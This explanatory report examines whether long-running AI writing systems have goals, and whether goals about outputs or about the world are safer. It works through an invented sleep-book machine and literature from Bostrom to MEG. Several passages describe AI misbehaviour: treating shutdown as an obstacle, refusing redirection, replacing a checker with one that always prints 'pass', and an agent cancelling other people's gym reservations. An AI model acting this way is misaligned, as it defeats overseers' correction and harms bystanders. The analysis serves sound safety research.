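# Task-completion goals and goals about the world in long-running AI processes

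## A machine that writes books from papers

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one response at a time. In a long-running AI process, a program calls such a model repeatedly, stores its output, gives it tools such as a search engine, and continues for hours, days or weeks until a piece of work is done. Companies already use these processes to write software, search scientific databases and draft long documents.

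Writing a book from papers involves choices that nobody made in advance, such as which sources to use, what to do first, and what to do after something fails. When a person makes choices like these, we explain them by the person's goals. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, have argued for well over a decade about whether the same explanation fits machines and which goals would be dangerous for a machine to have. One old hope is that a machine with a job that ends is safer than one with an endless mission. Writing a book is a convenient case for examining this hope because it takes weeks of planning and then ends.

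### The loop

In this invented example, an operator wants a system to write a popular book about sleep, based on published research. A search has turned up 400 candidate papers, and the book has room for 60 of them across eight chapters. The system runs for 30 days without supervision.

The system reads each of the 400 papers and writes a short record of its question, method, main finding and weak points. It then ranks the papers by how much each would add to the book, rather than by quality, so a fifth excellent trial of the same sleeping pill ranks below a middling study of something no other paper covers. The system drops the 340 lowest-ranked papers and assigns the remaining 60 to chapters, seven or eight to each on average. At this point the ranking often needs repair. For example, the chapter on dreams may have fourteen good papers and the chapter on shift work only two.

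The system then drafts the book chapter by chapter and checks each draft against its sources. A failed check can require more than a new sentence. Suppose the system finds on day 14 that a journal has retracted the central study of chapter five. It could cut the claim, bring back one of the 340 rejected papers, or merge chapter five into chapter six and add a new chapter in its place. Each option changes the plan for the next two weeks. The loop stops when all eight chapters pass their checks or on day 30, whichever comes first.

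Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Academic Survey*, describe a real system much like this one. It writes academic surveys, which review the literature of a field, using stored descriptions of about two million papers. One component turns the topic into search queries, and a conventional search program returns candidate papers. Another component builds an outline from what those papers cover. A router then compares each paper with the outline's sections and may assign it to several or none. Other components plan the paragraphs, plan the claims with their citations, and draft the text.

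The system most resembles the sleep-book machine in its checking stage. A reviewing component reads each of the more substantial subsections, then accepts it, revises a paragraph, replans a paragraph, or replans the whole subsection. The cycle ends when the component accepts the subsection or the system reaches a fixed limit on retries. If it reaches the limit, the system keeps the latest complete version that passed its mechanical checks on citations and formatting. Xu and colleagues report an overall score of 4.34, against 4.03 for the strongest competitor, which is a modest lead on a benchmark they built themselves. But in blind comparisons, experts also preferred the system's surveys to those of a simple retrieve-and-write program on 27 of 30 topics.

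*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) includes the prompt its authors used to have a group of AI agents turn a body of notes into a paper. The agents had to produce a manuscript "ready for submission to a reputable journal". Five reviewing agents examined each draft, and the rounds were to continue until a review found no major issues. The agents worked out the rest of the process themselves, including what further development the paper needed. The prompt sets no maximum number of rounds, whereas the sleep-book run ends on day 30 whatever the reviewers think.

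### Books that machines have written

The best-known early attempt was much simpler. In April 2019 the publisher Springer Nature announced *Lithium-Ion Batteries*, a book by Beta Writer, an algorithm it had developed with Goethe University Frankfurt. According to the announcement (*Springer Nature publishes its first machine-generated book*, 2019), Beta Writer selected articles from the publisher's own platform, grouped them by similarity into chapters and sections, and wrote summaries with links to the originals. The publisher's page for the book adds that Springer Nature left the text unedited so that readers could see the limits of the method.

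Physics Today's *Here come the robot authors* (2019) put the number of source papers at 1,086 and quoted the title of the fourth chapter, "Models, SOC, Maximum, Time, Cell, Data, Parameters." The reviewer also noticed that the book had no machine-written preface, and guessed that an overview of a whole field requires strong choices about what to leave out. The reviewer added that Beta Writer probably couldn't explain why it wrote the book either. That remark, though it reads as a joke, describes the design fairly. Beta Writer grouped and summarised papers and assembled the results into a book. Springer Nature described no stage at which the software could evaluate chapter four and determine that the book needed different chapters.

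Axios' *An AI-written science book* quoted Kristian Hammond, a professor at Northwestern University, on software that could read several texts and synthesise their ideas: "We're not even in the ballpark of that." Hammond had a point in 2019, but the remark is badly out of date now. Springer Nature soon changed course, though towards more human involvement. *Springer Nature advances its machine-generated tools and offers a new book format* (2021) introduced books that mix human-written text with machine-generated literature overviews.

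People still play a large part in more recent book projects. *CoAuthorAI* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that retrieves sources, drafts text and links the references, while human experts design the outline and revise sentence by sentence. The project produced *AI for Rock Dynamics*, a book published by Springer Nature. In a human evaluation of 100 articles, the software's text reached a satisfaction rate of 82%. In a test on 500 literature-review chapters, its best recall in matching the reference chapters' headings was 98%. *CoWriter* (2026), which presents another co-writing system, argues that factual writing from sources needs a person to verify claims, shape the perspective and steer the narrative.

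The sleep-book system does all of that alone. It may well produce worse books as a result, but this makes it a more useful example for this report. When an expert draws up the outline, the expert's goals explain why the book has the chapters it has. Without the expert, whom Xu and colleagues largely removed from the writing of surveys, something else has to explain the choice of chapters.

### Model, system and a few other terms

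The AI's goal could come from the model or from the system. The *model* is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text, and it stays the same throughout the sleep-book run. The *system* is the model plus the loop, the memory and the tools around it. The list of 60 papers, the chapter plan and the note about the retracted study are all stored in files, and the loop feeds them back to the model when they are needed. Xu and colleagues keep the equivalent information in an explicit record with separate parts for the literature, the organisation, the writing and the final assembly. Rewriting the plan file on day 10 would change what the system does for the rest of the month without changing the model. So "the AI has a goal" is ambiguous even if we agree on what a goal is, because "the AI" could mean the model or the system.

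The *output* is what the system formally hands over, in this case the manuscript. The *world state* is how things are outside that output. It includes whether a publisher accepts the book and whether its readers sleep better, as well as things much closer to the machine, such as how many processors it runs on, what its files contain and what its operator believes about its progress.

An *instrumental goal* is a goal pursued because it helps to achieve another goal. If the system tries to get access to a paywalled paper, it does so only because it needs the data for chapter three. Keeping a backup of the manuscript is also an instrumental goal.

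Developers often train models by trial and reward. The model acts, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An *episode* is all the actions that share one reward. For the sleep-book model, an episode was a single paragraph if the developers scored each paragraph separately, or a whole month of work if they scored only finished books.

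A system's *horizon* is how far into the future it takes consequences into account when making choices. Keeping a paper on day 3 because a chapter will need it on day 20 requires a horizon of at least 17 days. A system that chose papers so that its book would get good reviews next year would have a horizon far beyond its own deadline.

### Tools, genies and services

A machine that writes science books has been a thought experiment in this field since 2014. That year Katja Grace ran an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI that far exceeds human ability. Bostrom sorts such AI into four "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. A tool is not designed to behave in a goal-directed way. Bostrom thinks all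 four could be made to do more or less the same things, but that they differ in how people might control them.

*Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014) classifies machines mainly by how far they act on a set of preferences and how much of a continuing say humans have in what they do. Grace called a machine that is low on both scales an "autonomous tool". Her example was an AI that keeps reading scientific papers and writing accurate, engaging science books, without trying to become more efficient at it or to bring about any particular outcome. Grace thought such machines plausible only for a limited range of tasks, where a designer can supply nearly all the direction beforehand. Beta Writer fits that description well, and much better than a system that reorganises its own book on day 14.

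People already disagreed about whether a capable machine could do without goals. Holden Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that it could, in a passage that Grace reprinted in *Superintelligence 16*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. On Karnofsky's account, an agent calculates the best action and executes it, while a tool calculates the best action and shows it to a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, had argued that even an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, needs goals in order to decide how to think, because it must plan what to learn and pick its answer from an enormous number of possible ones. The sleep-book system partly supports both views. It ends by displaying a manuscript for a person to use or discard, much as Google Maps displays a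 route, but it produces that manuscript by executing a month of actions that nobody looked at first.

Yudkowsky thought some goals were less dangerous than others. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, sets out the proposal to build what Bostrom would call a genie. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. A task-based AGI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a limited amount of effort and resources. More effort must not keep making the result count as better, or the task never really ends.

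The entry gives several reasons why this might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. The machine can consult its user before and during the work, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. People would have to describe what it means to do one job safely, which may be simpler than describing everything that humans value. Yudkowsky estimated that the problem might go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The drawback is moral hazard, since users will be tempted to misuse a machine that carries out their orders for as long as they have it.

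Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion attached to the entry that this sort of genie needs a human for every medium-term or long-term decision, which would quickly become impractical. That seems right, and the 30-day run is one result of the problem he described. The operator gives a single order of limited scope, and the machine makes all the medium-term decisions itself.

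*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) moves further from the picture of a single machine with a mind. It describes advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, with agents as one class of product among many, and argues that systems with bounded goals could together provide very general abilities. One service might rank papers, another draft and another check citations, without any of them having the goal of finishing the book. Internally, the survey-writing system of Xu and colleagues looks much like this, but a shared record and a rule for when to try again tie its components together. Drexler considered the conditions for avoiding unplanned, emergent agent-like behaviour a subject for "further study".

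These writers had hypothetical machines in mind, most of them far more capable than people, but the genie comparison is now applied to ordinary software. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) mentions an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The task was very limited, yet other customers lost their places because of how the agent completed it. The paper proposes a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant.

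The sleep-book system raises two questions. Does it have a goal, or does it only run a procedure that people find easy to describe as having one? If it has a *task-completion goal*, meaning the aim that an assigned piece of work be finished, does it matter for safety whether "finished" refers to the contents of a manuscript or to something in the world, such as a publisher's acceptance of it?

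## Does planning to finish a task amount to having a goal?

On day 14 the sleep-book system finds the retraction and replans two weeks of work. A natural explanation is that it wants to finish the book. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests of whether such an explanation is true, or at least useful. The tests give different results, mostly because the people who proposed them use the word "goal" for different purposes. Some want to predict what a machine will do next, and others want to know whether it would resist being switched off.

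### Predicting a machine by its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett sets the lowest bar for having a goal. On his view, we may ascribe goals to anything whose behaviour we predict better by doing so. *Kinds of Minds* (Dennett, 1996) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, which is enough for a dropped stone. In the design stance, we assume that the thing works as its maker intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires. People take this stance when they play against a chess computer, because they can't follow its calculations but can expect it to take an undefended queen.

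The sleep-book system passes easily. If we assume only that it is trying to finish an accurate book by day 30, we can predict that it will do something about the retracted study and look for more papers on shift work. The design stance helps less, since no designer decided what should happen to chapter five. The design stance works better for Beta Writer, because we can predict its chapters more accurately from the fact that it grouped articles by similarity than from any guess about the book it was aiming for.

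In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett explains why passing this test can mean very little. We could say that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room near 68 degrees, but a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70 explains everything the goal was supposed to explain. The book system is harder to reduce in this way. Its responses to a retraction, a thin chapter and a paywall have no common trigger, and their obvious common feature is that each brings the book closer to completion. The same network does the same kind of arithmetic in all three cases, but nobody can use that description to predict what the system will do about chapter five.

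A more general problem is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. For any system, we can define a function that gives the exact sequence of actions it took a score of 1 and everything else 0. The system maximises that function perfectly, and a rock maximises one that gives lying still a score of 1. If maximising some utility function were enough to have a goal, everything would have one, and learning that the book system has a goal would tell us nothing. This is the triviality objection, and any useful test for goals must overcome it.

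*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two game-playing programs. One searches possible continuations and picks the move with the best worst case, and the other reads its moves from a table. The searching program looks as if it is trying to win. "Following its table" is an oddly complicated goal to ascribe to the other program, and it predicts nothing about a position that isn't in the table. We ascribe goals to predict behaviour in new situations. "Doing exactly what it did" fails as a goal because it predicts nothing about day 15, whereas "finishing the book" predicts quite a lot.

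### Wanting as persistence

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition doesn't depend on the AI's feelings or inner workings. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

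Soares argues that this kind of wanting and skill at long tasks are more or less the same thing. A long task in the real world keeps producing surprises. A plan written on the first day would need a branch for every possible surprise and for whatever followed it, so it would soon be too large to write down. It is more practical to look at what has happened and plan again. Each new plan also has to aim at the same target, because a planner that changed targets after every setback would rarely reach one. Soares concluded that it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, for AI to become good at long tasks without showing more wanting. In 2023, Soares thought AI was still bad at tasks such as writing a long series of books with lots of foreshadowing.

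By this test, the sleep-book system wants a finished book, at least up to a point. If it gets a different set of 400 papers, or a different study is retracted, it still delivers eight checked chapters. But the answer depends on which obstacles we include. A commenter on the post pointed out that a chess program can win against any sequence of moves but does nothing if its opponent flips the board over. Similarly, the book system might work around a paywall but stop when the operator's account runs out of money. Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree, so the system can still count as wanting to finish, but we need to specify which obstacles it would overcome.

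The definition handles the triviality objection fairly well. It counts a system as wanting something only if the system finds another route when the first one is blocked. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from many starting points, but it fails this test because a low wall stops it for good. The made-up goal of performing one exact sequence of actions also fails, because there is no other route to it.

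The argument ends with the worry that a system good at overcoming obstacles to its plans would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. In a later review of the post, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, described its main point as a duality. Investors complain that language models don't pursue long-term goals on their own, while people worried about AI are relieved by this, so what investors would call progress is bad news for people worried about AI. Byrnes didn't think that disaster followed. An AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and integrity could take priority when the two conflict. It could have a desire that doesn't extend to situations where turning on its operators would help fulfill it. Or people could keep humans in the loop and not build such systems at all.

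### Whether a new prompt changes the goal

In the discussion under Soares's post, Paul Christiano objected to inferring from a system's skill that it wants something. Suppose a system is good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" Christiano's test is to ask it the same question about Y. If it is equally helpful, it was only using its skill at working out which actions lead to which results, and had no attachment to X. Christiano thought even foreshadowing doesn't seem to need such an attachment, since a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then plant hints.

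In a system like this, people choose the goal by choosing the prompt, but arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to control or test what it wants. Christiano thought Soares had conflated two claims. The first is that a system which completes a long task wanted, by definition, to complete it. The second is that an AI which wants something will undermine the tests and safety measures around it. The first claim uses "want" in a weaker sense than the second, and Christiano wrote that "most of the oomph is coming from equivocating between definitions of want."

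Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended the broader use of the word. He said that suitably prompted language models running in a loop already want things, and that wanting comes in degrees. He treated how far people can see and control those wants as an important but separate question, saying "we shouldn't hardcode that inability into our definition".

Kokotajlo is right that a controllable want is still a want, but Christiano's objection to the post's argument seems correct. Replanning around retractions doesn't imply that a system will resist shutdown unless the system would also keep pursuing its target after being told to drop it, and a month of skilful replanning is no evidence that it would. Suppose that on day 20 the operator tells the system to abandon the book and write a ten-page leaflet on jet lag. One system might drop six finished chapters and start on the leaflet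 while another finds a reason to finish the book first, even if both behaved identically for the first 19 days.

Even when people can replace an agent's goal, the agent may do damage before they do. Schneier and Raghavan's gym-booking agent was pursuing exactly the goal its user gave it. Christiano's reply concerns systems that have hidden aims or refuse to be redirected, so it does not address the harm a badly chosen instruction can cause.

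### A bet on novels

In the comments, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked for some of the predictions that Soares's argument implies. Turner also made a prediction based on the opposing view, giving a 70% chance that by December 1, 2025, AI could write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with randomly chosen novels from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be blinded human raters, or AI raters that agreed with humans closely enough. Turner expected AI to do this without acquiring general goals that carried over from one situation to another.

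Nobody seems to have run that contest by the deadline. Late in 2025, commenters on *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) were still suggesting that someone hold one, and noted that it would need judges willing to read whole AI-written novels. The closest evidence from the time concerns short excerpts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 paired judgments from 28 readers with training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers preferred the human excerpts by roughly eight to one on writing quality. The general readers preferred the AI excerpts by about 1.8 to one. The AI did better after training on copyrighted books.

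Writing whole books is a harder test. *AutoFiction*, a platform for generating and reviewing long fiction, had 41 AI-written books when its creators described it in 2026. Early readers found interesting concepts and descriptions, but also repetition, weak dialogue and poor coherence over long stretches. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) found that recent models' prose often still sounded like an assistant's. It reports that a model trained specifically for creative writing beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations of writing quality.

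Turner's prediction has no official result, but the evidence suggests it would have failed at the deadline, at least with the bookstore as the standard. The prediction tells us much less about goals, because even a clear success would not have shown whether the successful system had wants that carried over between situations. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure that.

### Changing what the actions do

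*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is one attempt at such a measurement. It uses cause and effect to define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

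In their worked example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. It can choose left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, and the mouse learns this and switches to choosing left, then the cheese was part of the reason for its earlier choice. Changing the ice provides a similar test. With the original cheese odds, a mouse that learns it will slip more often than not should choose left in order to go right.

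This answers the triviality objection. The rock perfectly maximises "lie still in this pipe", but it fails the test because it can't adapt to anything. If we judged only by what a system actually does, we could mistake the rock for an agent that is very good at saving water.

For the book system, an experimenter could make the checking tool reject any chapter with fewer than ten sources and have the operator announce the change. A system that plans towards passing chapters will start to bring back rejected papers. The experimenter could also leave the checks alone and change what publishers accept. If the manuscript changes in response, the system is trying to get the book accepted as well as to pass the checks. The test can therefore show what a goal is about, as well as whether there is one.

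Kenton and colleagues add that the answer depends on whether we include the process that made the system. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat keeps working as before and makes the room ever colder, so it fails the test. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, they consider a training process an agent but say that the trained policy it produces (a fixed rule for choosing actions) generally isn't one, because it stops adapting when training stops.

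Language models make this less clear. The frozen network inside the book system can read that the checking tool has changed and choose differently without retraining. An unannounced change is harder to adapt to, because the system would have to infer it from a run of failed chapters.

### Putting a number on it

A yes-or-no test can't tell us whether the system is strongly directed at finishing the book or only slightly. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random:

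$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the system follows, $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The policies $\pi^{\text{maxent}}$ are the predictions we try out, one for each achievable level of success at $U$. Each is as random as it can be while reaching its level. Including the lower levels means that a clumsy system can still count as pursuing a goal. The formula takes the score of the prediction that fits best and subtracts the score of a random guess.

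Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction also gives an 80% chance of walking towards the cheese, and its average log score is −0.50. A coin-flip prediction scores −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always walks away from it, because MEG measures how far behaviour is from chance in either direction.

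We can do the same for an invented decision in the sleep-book run. After a failed check, the system has four options, and one of them is best for getting the chapter to pass. If it picks that one 90% of the time and chooses equally among the others the rest of the time, its MEG towards passing is about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.39. Over 200 similar decisions, the total is about 190. This total measures the amount of evidence, and a month of work supplies much more of it than one step towards some cheese. It doesn't mean the system wants its chapters to pass a thousand times more than the first mouse wants cheese.

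Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of having that goal than reaching a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid, where a program had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, MEG towards the official goal fell, because more policies would have reached it. But the program always went to the nearest part of the area, so it still scored highly for a narrower goal that nobody had given it. Something similar could happen with books. Producing 300 pages is easy for a language model, so it is weak evidence of the model's goals. If the pages consistently suit the quirks of one automatic checker, that would be evidence of a much narrower goal than "write a good book".

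The triviality objection also causes a problem for systems that write. If we allow every possible utility function over a system's own actions, any system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score for goal-directedness. A program that fills 300 pages with the word "sleep" would score as high as the sleep-book system. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. They propose measuring it towards something other than the system's actions, such as whether a chapter passes an independent check. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

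They also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. For example, if the sleep-book system is aiming at acceptance by a publisher and can influence the publisher only through the manuscript, it will look at least as strongly directed at the manuscript as at acceptance. We therefore can't tell from watching it work hard on the manuscript whether it is aiming at anything further away.

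Computing MEG requires an environment where researchers can run many different policies, and the calculation may become unmanageable for large problems. MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations tested, so a goal that fits the first 19 days perfectly might not fit day 20.

### The model and the system around it

Many of these verdicts change depending on whether we count the files as part of the system. Suppose someone replaces the files overnight on day 10 with a half-finished plan, recipes and notes for a cookbook. The same network would presumably spend the next 20 days writing a cookbook. The aim of writing about sleep was in the files, and the network supplied the skill. The network and files together therefore have the goal of writing a book about sleep, while the network alone shows at most a tendency to carry on with whatever plan it reads.

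Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, see this arrangement as good news because systems that call a language model repeatedly can keep their goals in ordinary language, where people can read them. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, argued similarly in the discussion with Christiano and Kokotajlo that people wrote the prompts and the loop and understand why they work, so the system can reach long-term results even though its central component may have no long-term goals. Companies often get long-term results from employees who think no further than the current week. Greenblatt added that the advantage could disappear if most of the system's ability came from heavy training by reward, which might put goals into the network itself.

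The cookbook swap suggests a way to look for such goals. If a goal changes when the files change, it came from the files. If the network pursued some other goal under both plans, such as satisfying the checking tool even at the reader's expense, that might be the network's own goal. Christiano's question about X and Y is about goals that stay the same when the files change.

However, inspecting a system's parts one at a time isn't enough to show that the whole is harmless. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a common training design in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor is trained only to choose actions the critic rates highly. Someone who draws the critic as the only agent, and treats the actor as machinery, will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward, when the two together clearly are. Drexler's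 separate services could mislead us in the same way, since the combination can have the aim of finishing a book even if none of its parts does.

### Knowing how the world works

A system that replans well presumably has some idea of what its actions will lead to. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for agents that take a goal as an input and can achieve a wide range of goals with many steps, with a success rate within a fixed margin of the best possible agent's. Any such agent must have learned a model that predicts what its actions do, though an agent that plans only one step ahead doesn't need one. Someone who can observe only the agent's choices can recover the model. The longer the goals the agent can handle and the less often it fails, the more accurate the model must be.

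The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, an archive might supply each requested paper with some unknown probability. The agent can succeed either by getting at most *k* papers from 100 requests or by getting more than *k*, and its first action commits it to one of these. A competent agent might bet on more than *k* when *k* is 20 and on at most *k* when *k* is 95. If it switches at around 70, we can infer from its choices that the archive supplies about 70% of requests. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), an earlier paper on the same theme, uses a similar method. Its algorithm mixes two changes to the environment in different proportions and finds the mixture at which the agent's best decision changes.

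A book-writing system's competence doesn't imply that it has goals about the world. A world model predicts what would happen after each action, and a goal specifies which of those results to bring about. The proof depends on this distinction, since the experimenter gives the same agent one goal after another while its knowledge stays the same. That agent is very close to the system Christiano had in mind, which helps with Y as readily as with X. The theorem also assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and publishing isn't like that. Still, if a system's goal ever came to include publishers, it could act on what it knows about how they behave, which would be harder for a system without that knowledge.

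### Measuring language models

This leaves open how goal-directed real language models are. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) distinguish between failing at a task because the model lacks an ability and failing because it doesn't use an ability it has. They count only the second as a lack of goal-directedness. In an invented case, the sleep-book model finds 95 of 100 planted citation errors when checking citations is its only job, but only 60 when it is also writing the book. The drop suggests that it isn't fully using its abilities on the book.

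Most models were not fully goal-directed on the four main tasks, which required them to combine several abilities. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence of how goal-directed current ones are. The method also avoids the triviality objection, because the experimenters choose the goal beforehand and measure only how fully the model uses its abilities to pursue it. Everitt and colleagues don't treat a low score as simply a defect. Many ethical principles require an agent to hold back, since the end doesn't justify every means, and a book system that would do anything to finish would be a bad one to own.

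More recent work has questioned whether behaviour alone is enough to show that a system has a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of what a model does with an examination of its internal representations, on the grounds that a system with the wrong objective may still look competent and helpful because looking helpful is useful to it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that anyone can measure goal-directedness independently of the observer. The book system partly supports this doubt, since whether it counts as goal-directed depends on where the observer draws the boundary and which outcomes the observer measures. But once those choices are fixed, the tests give answers that could turn out to be wrong, and the observer can't choose the result.

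The table applies each test to the sleep-book system.

| Test | The model without its files | The whole system | Answer to the triviality objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | At most a goal of following its prompt | Has the goal of finishing the book | A goal must predict behaviour in new situations |
| Behaviourist wanting | No want for this book | Wants to finish, against ordinary obstacles | The outcome must survive different starts and obstacles |
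| Redirection by a new prompt | Depends on whether any aim survives the change | Has no dangerous want if it drops the book when told to | None: it takes a goal as given and tries to change it |
| Causal test | Generally fails when frozen, but may adapt through what it reads | Passes if it replans when its actions have new effects | Fixed behaviour fails |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Score towards its own text is meaningless | High towards passing checks, unless passing is easy | Measure towards something other than the actions |
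| Use of abilities | Partial in most models tested by early 2025 | Unmeasured for a month-long book | The experimenter sets the goal beforehand |

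## What the goal is about: the output or the world

On day 3 the sleep-book system has one place left, in the chapter on shift work, and two papers that could fill it. Paper A fits the chapter better, scoring 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 against 0.7 for paper B. But B comes from a field that is short of money. Publicity from the book would probably bring B's field 500 units of new funding if B is featured, but bring A's field only 100 if A is. The editor also likes B's subject, so the chance that the publisher accepts the book is 0.8 with B and 0.6 with A. These numbers are invented, and we assume the system knows them all.

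An *output-directed goal* ranks possible outputs by their content, regardless of their effects. A *world-directed goal* ranks actions by the states of the world the system expects them to cause. The choice of paper depends on which kind of goal the system has.

| What the system cares about | Paper A | Paper B | Choice | Kind of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the chapter | 0.9 | 0.7 | A | Output-directed |
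| Funding for the paper's field | 100 | 500 | B | World-directed |
| Acceptance by the publisher | 0.6 | 0.8 | B | World-directed |

The system that picks A may predict that B would bring in more funding, but it doesn't consider funding when it chooses. Picking B isn't sinister either, and many human authors would do it. But a system that aims to increase funding for B's field also has a reason to exaggerate B's findings and to do many things unrelated to books.

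### Four things a goal can be about

The alignment researchers Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger set out a more general scheme in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021). They draw a line between an agent and its environment, called Cartesian after Descartes, who separated mind from matter. *Environmental states* lie outside the line, and *internal states*, such as memories, lie inside it. *Observations* cross it inwards, and *actions* cross it outwards.

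The agent works in a cycle. It uses its internal state to choose an action, such as requesting a paper from an archive. The action changes the environment, in this case by causing the archive to send the paper. The agent then observes the result, updates its internal state, and chooses its next action.

A utility function can attach value to environmental states, observations, internal states, or actions. A machine that wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, the field's stock example of a dangerous AI, values environmental states. A video-game player that wants to see a high score values observations, and a "meditation bot" that cares only about inner peace values internal states. Xu and Hubinger's "twitch-bot", which just wants to twitch, values actions.

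For a single decision, an environment-based agent chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{e'} P(e' \mid e, a)\, U_E(e')$$

where $P(e' \mid e, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ turns the present state of the environment, $e$, into $e'$, and $U_E(e')$ is the value of that new state, such as the number of paperclips in it. An action-based agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} U_A(a)$$

Twitch-bot has two actions, and $U_A$ is 1 for twitching and 0 for not twitching. The second formula contains no probabilities and no $e'$, so an agent could use it without knowing what twitching does. Agents in the full model add up utility over all future steps, but Twitch-bot counts only its next action, a restriction that Xu and Hubinger call time-limited myopia.

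A system that writes a book needs a slightly more complex goal than twitch-bot's. An agent with a purely action-based goal would hand over the same text whatever it had read, but the chapter on shift work should depend on the research on shift work. Xu and Hubinger allow mixed types, and they class question-answering agents as valuing combinations of internal states and actions, because such agents value different answers to different questions. The output-directed version of the sleep-book system belongs in the same class. A manuscript's score depends on its text and the papers the system has read, not on sales figures.

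### Why prefer a goal about outputs?

In a 2019 online discussion, Hubinger had already drawn a simpler distinction between objectives about the state of the world, about the system's own experience, and about its output. His experience category covers both observations and internal states in the later scheme.

He wanted the objective to be about output. He thought an objective about the state of the world turns too easily into full agency, with the system planning and acting to get the world it prefers. An objective about experience looks more modest, but the system might still gather resources to run simulations of itself having the right experiences. A milder version could occur in the sleep-book run. If the system values seeing the word "pass" from its checking tool, it could get what it values by replacing the tool with one that always prints "pass". A system that considers only its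 output, and not how that output will affect the world, has no reason to do either.

Hubinger said only that such a system might be safe, and ignoring consequences has an obvious drawback. Suppose a chapter on sleeping pills gives a dose ten times too high. A world-directed system whose goal included readers' welfare would correct the dose because it could harm them. An output-directed system would correct it only if accuracy about doses were part of its score, so whoever writes the score has to foresee the harm.

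### Rewriting one goal as the other

Another participant in the 2019 discussion worried that the distinction might be empty, because anyone can rewrite a goal about the world as a goal about outputs. Let $V$ be the value of a state of the world. Then give each possible manuscript $m$ the score

$$S(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(\text{world}) \mid \text{the system hands over } m\right]$$

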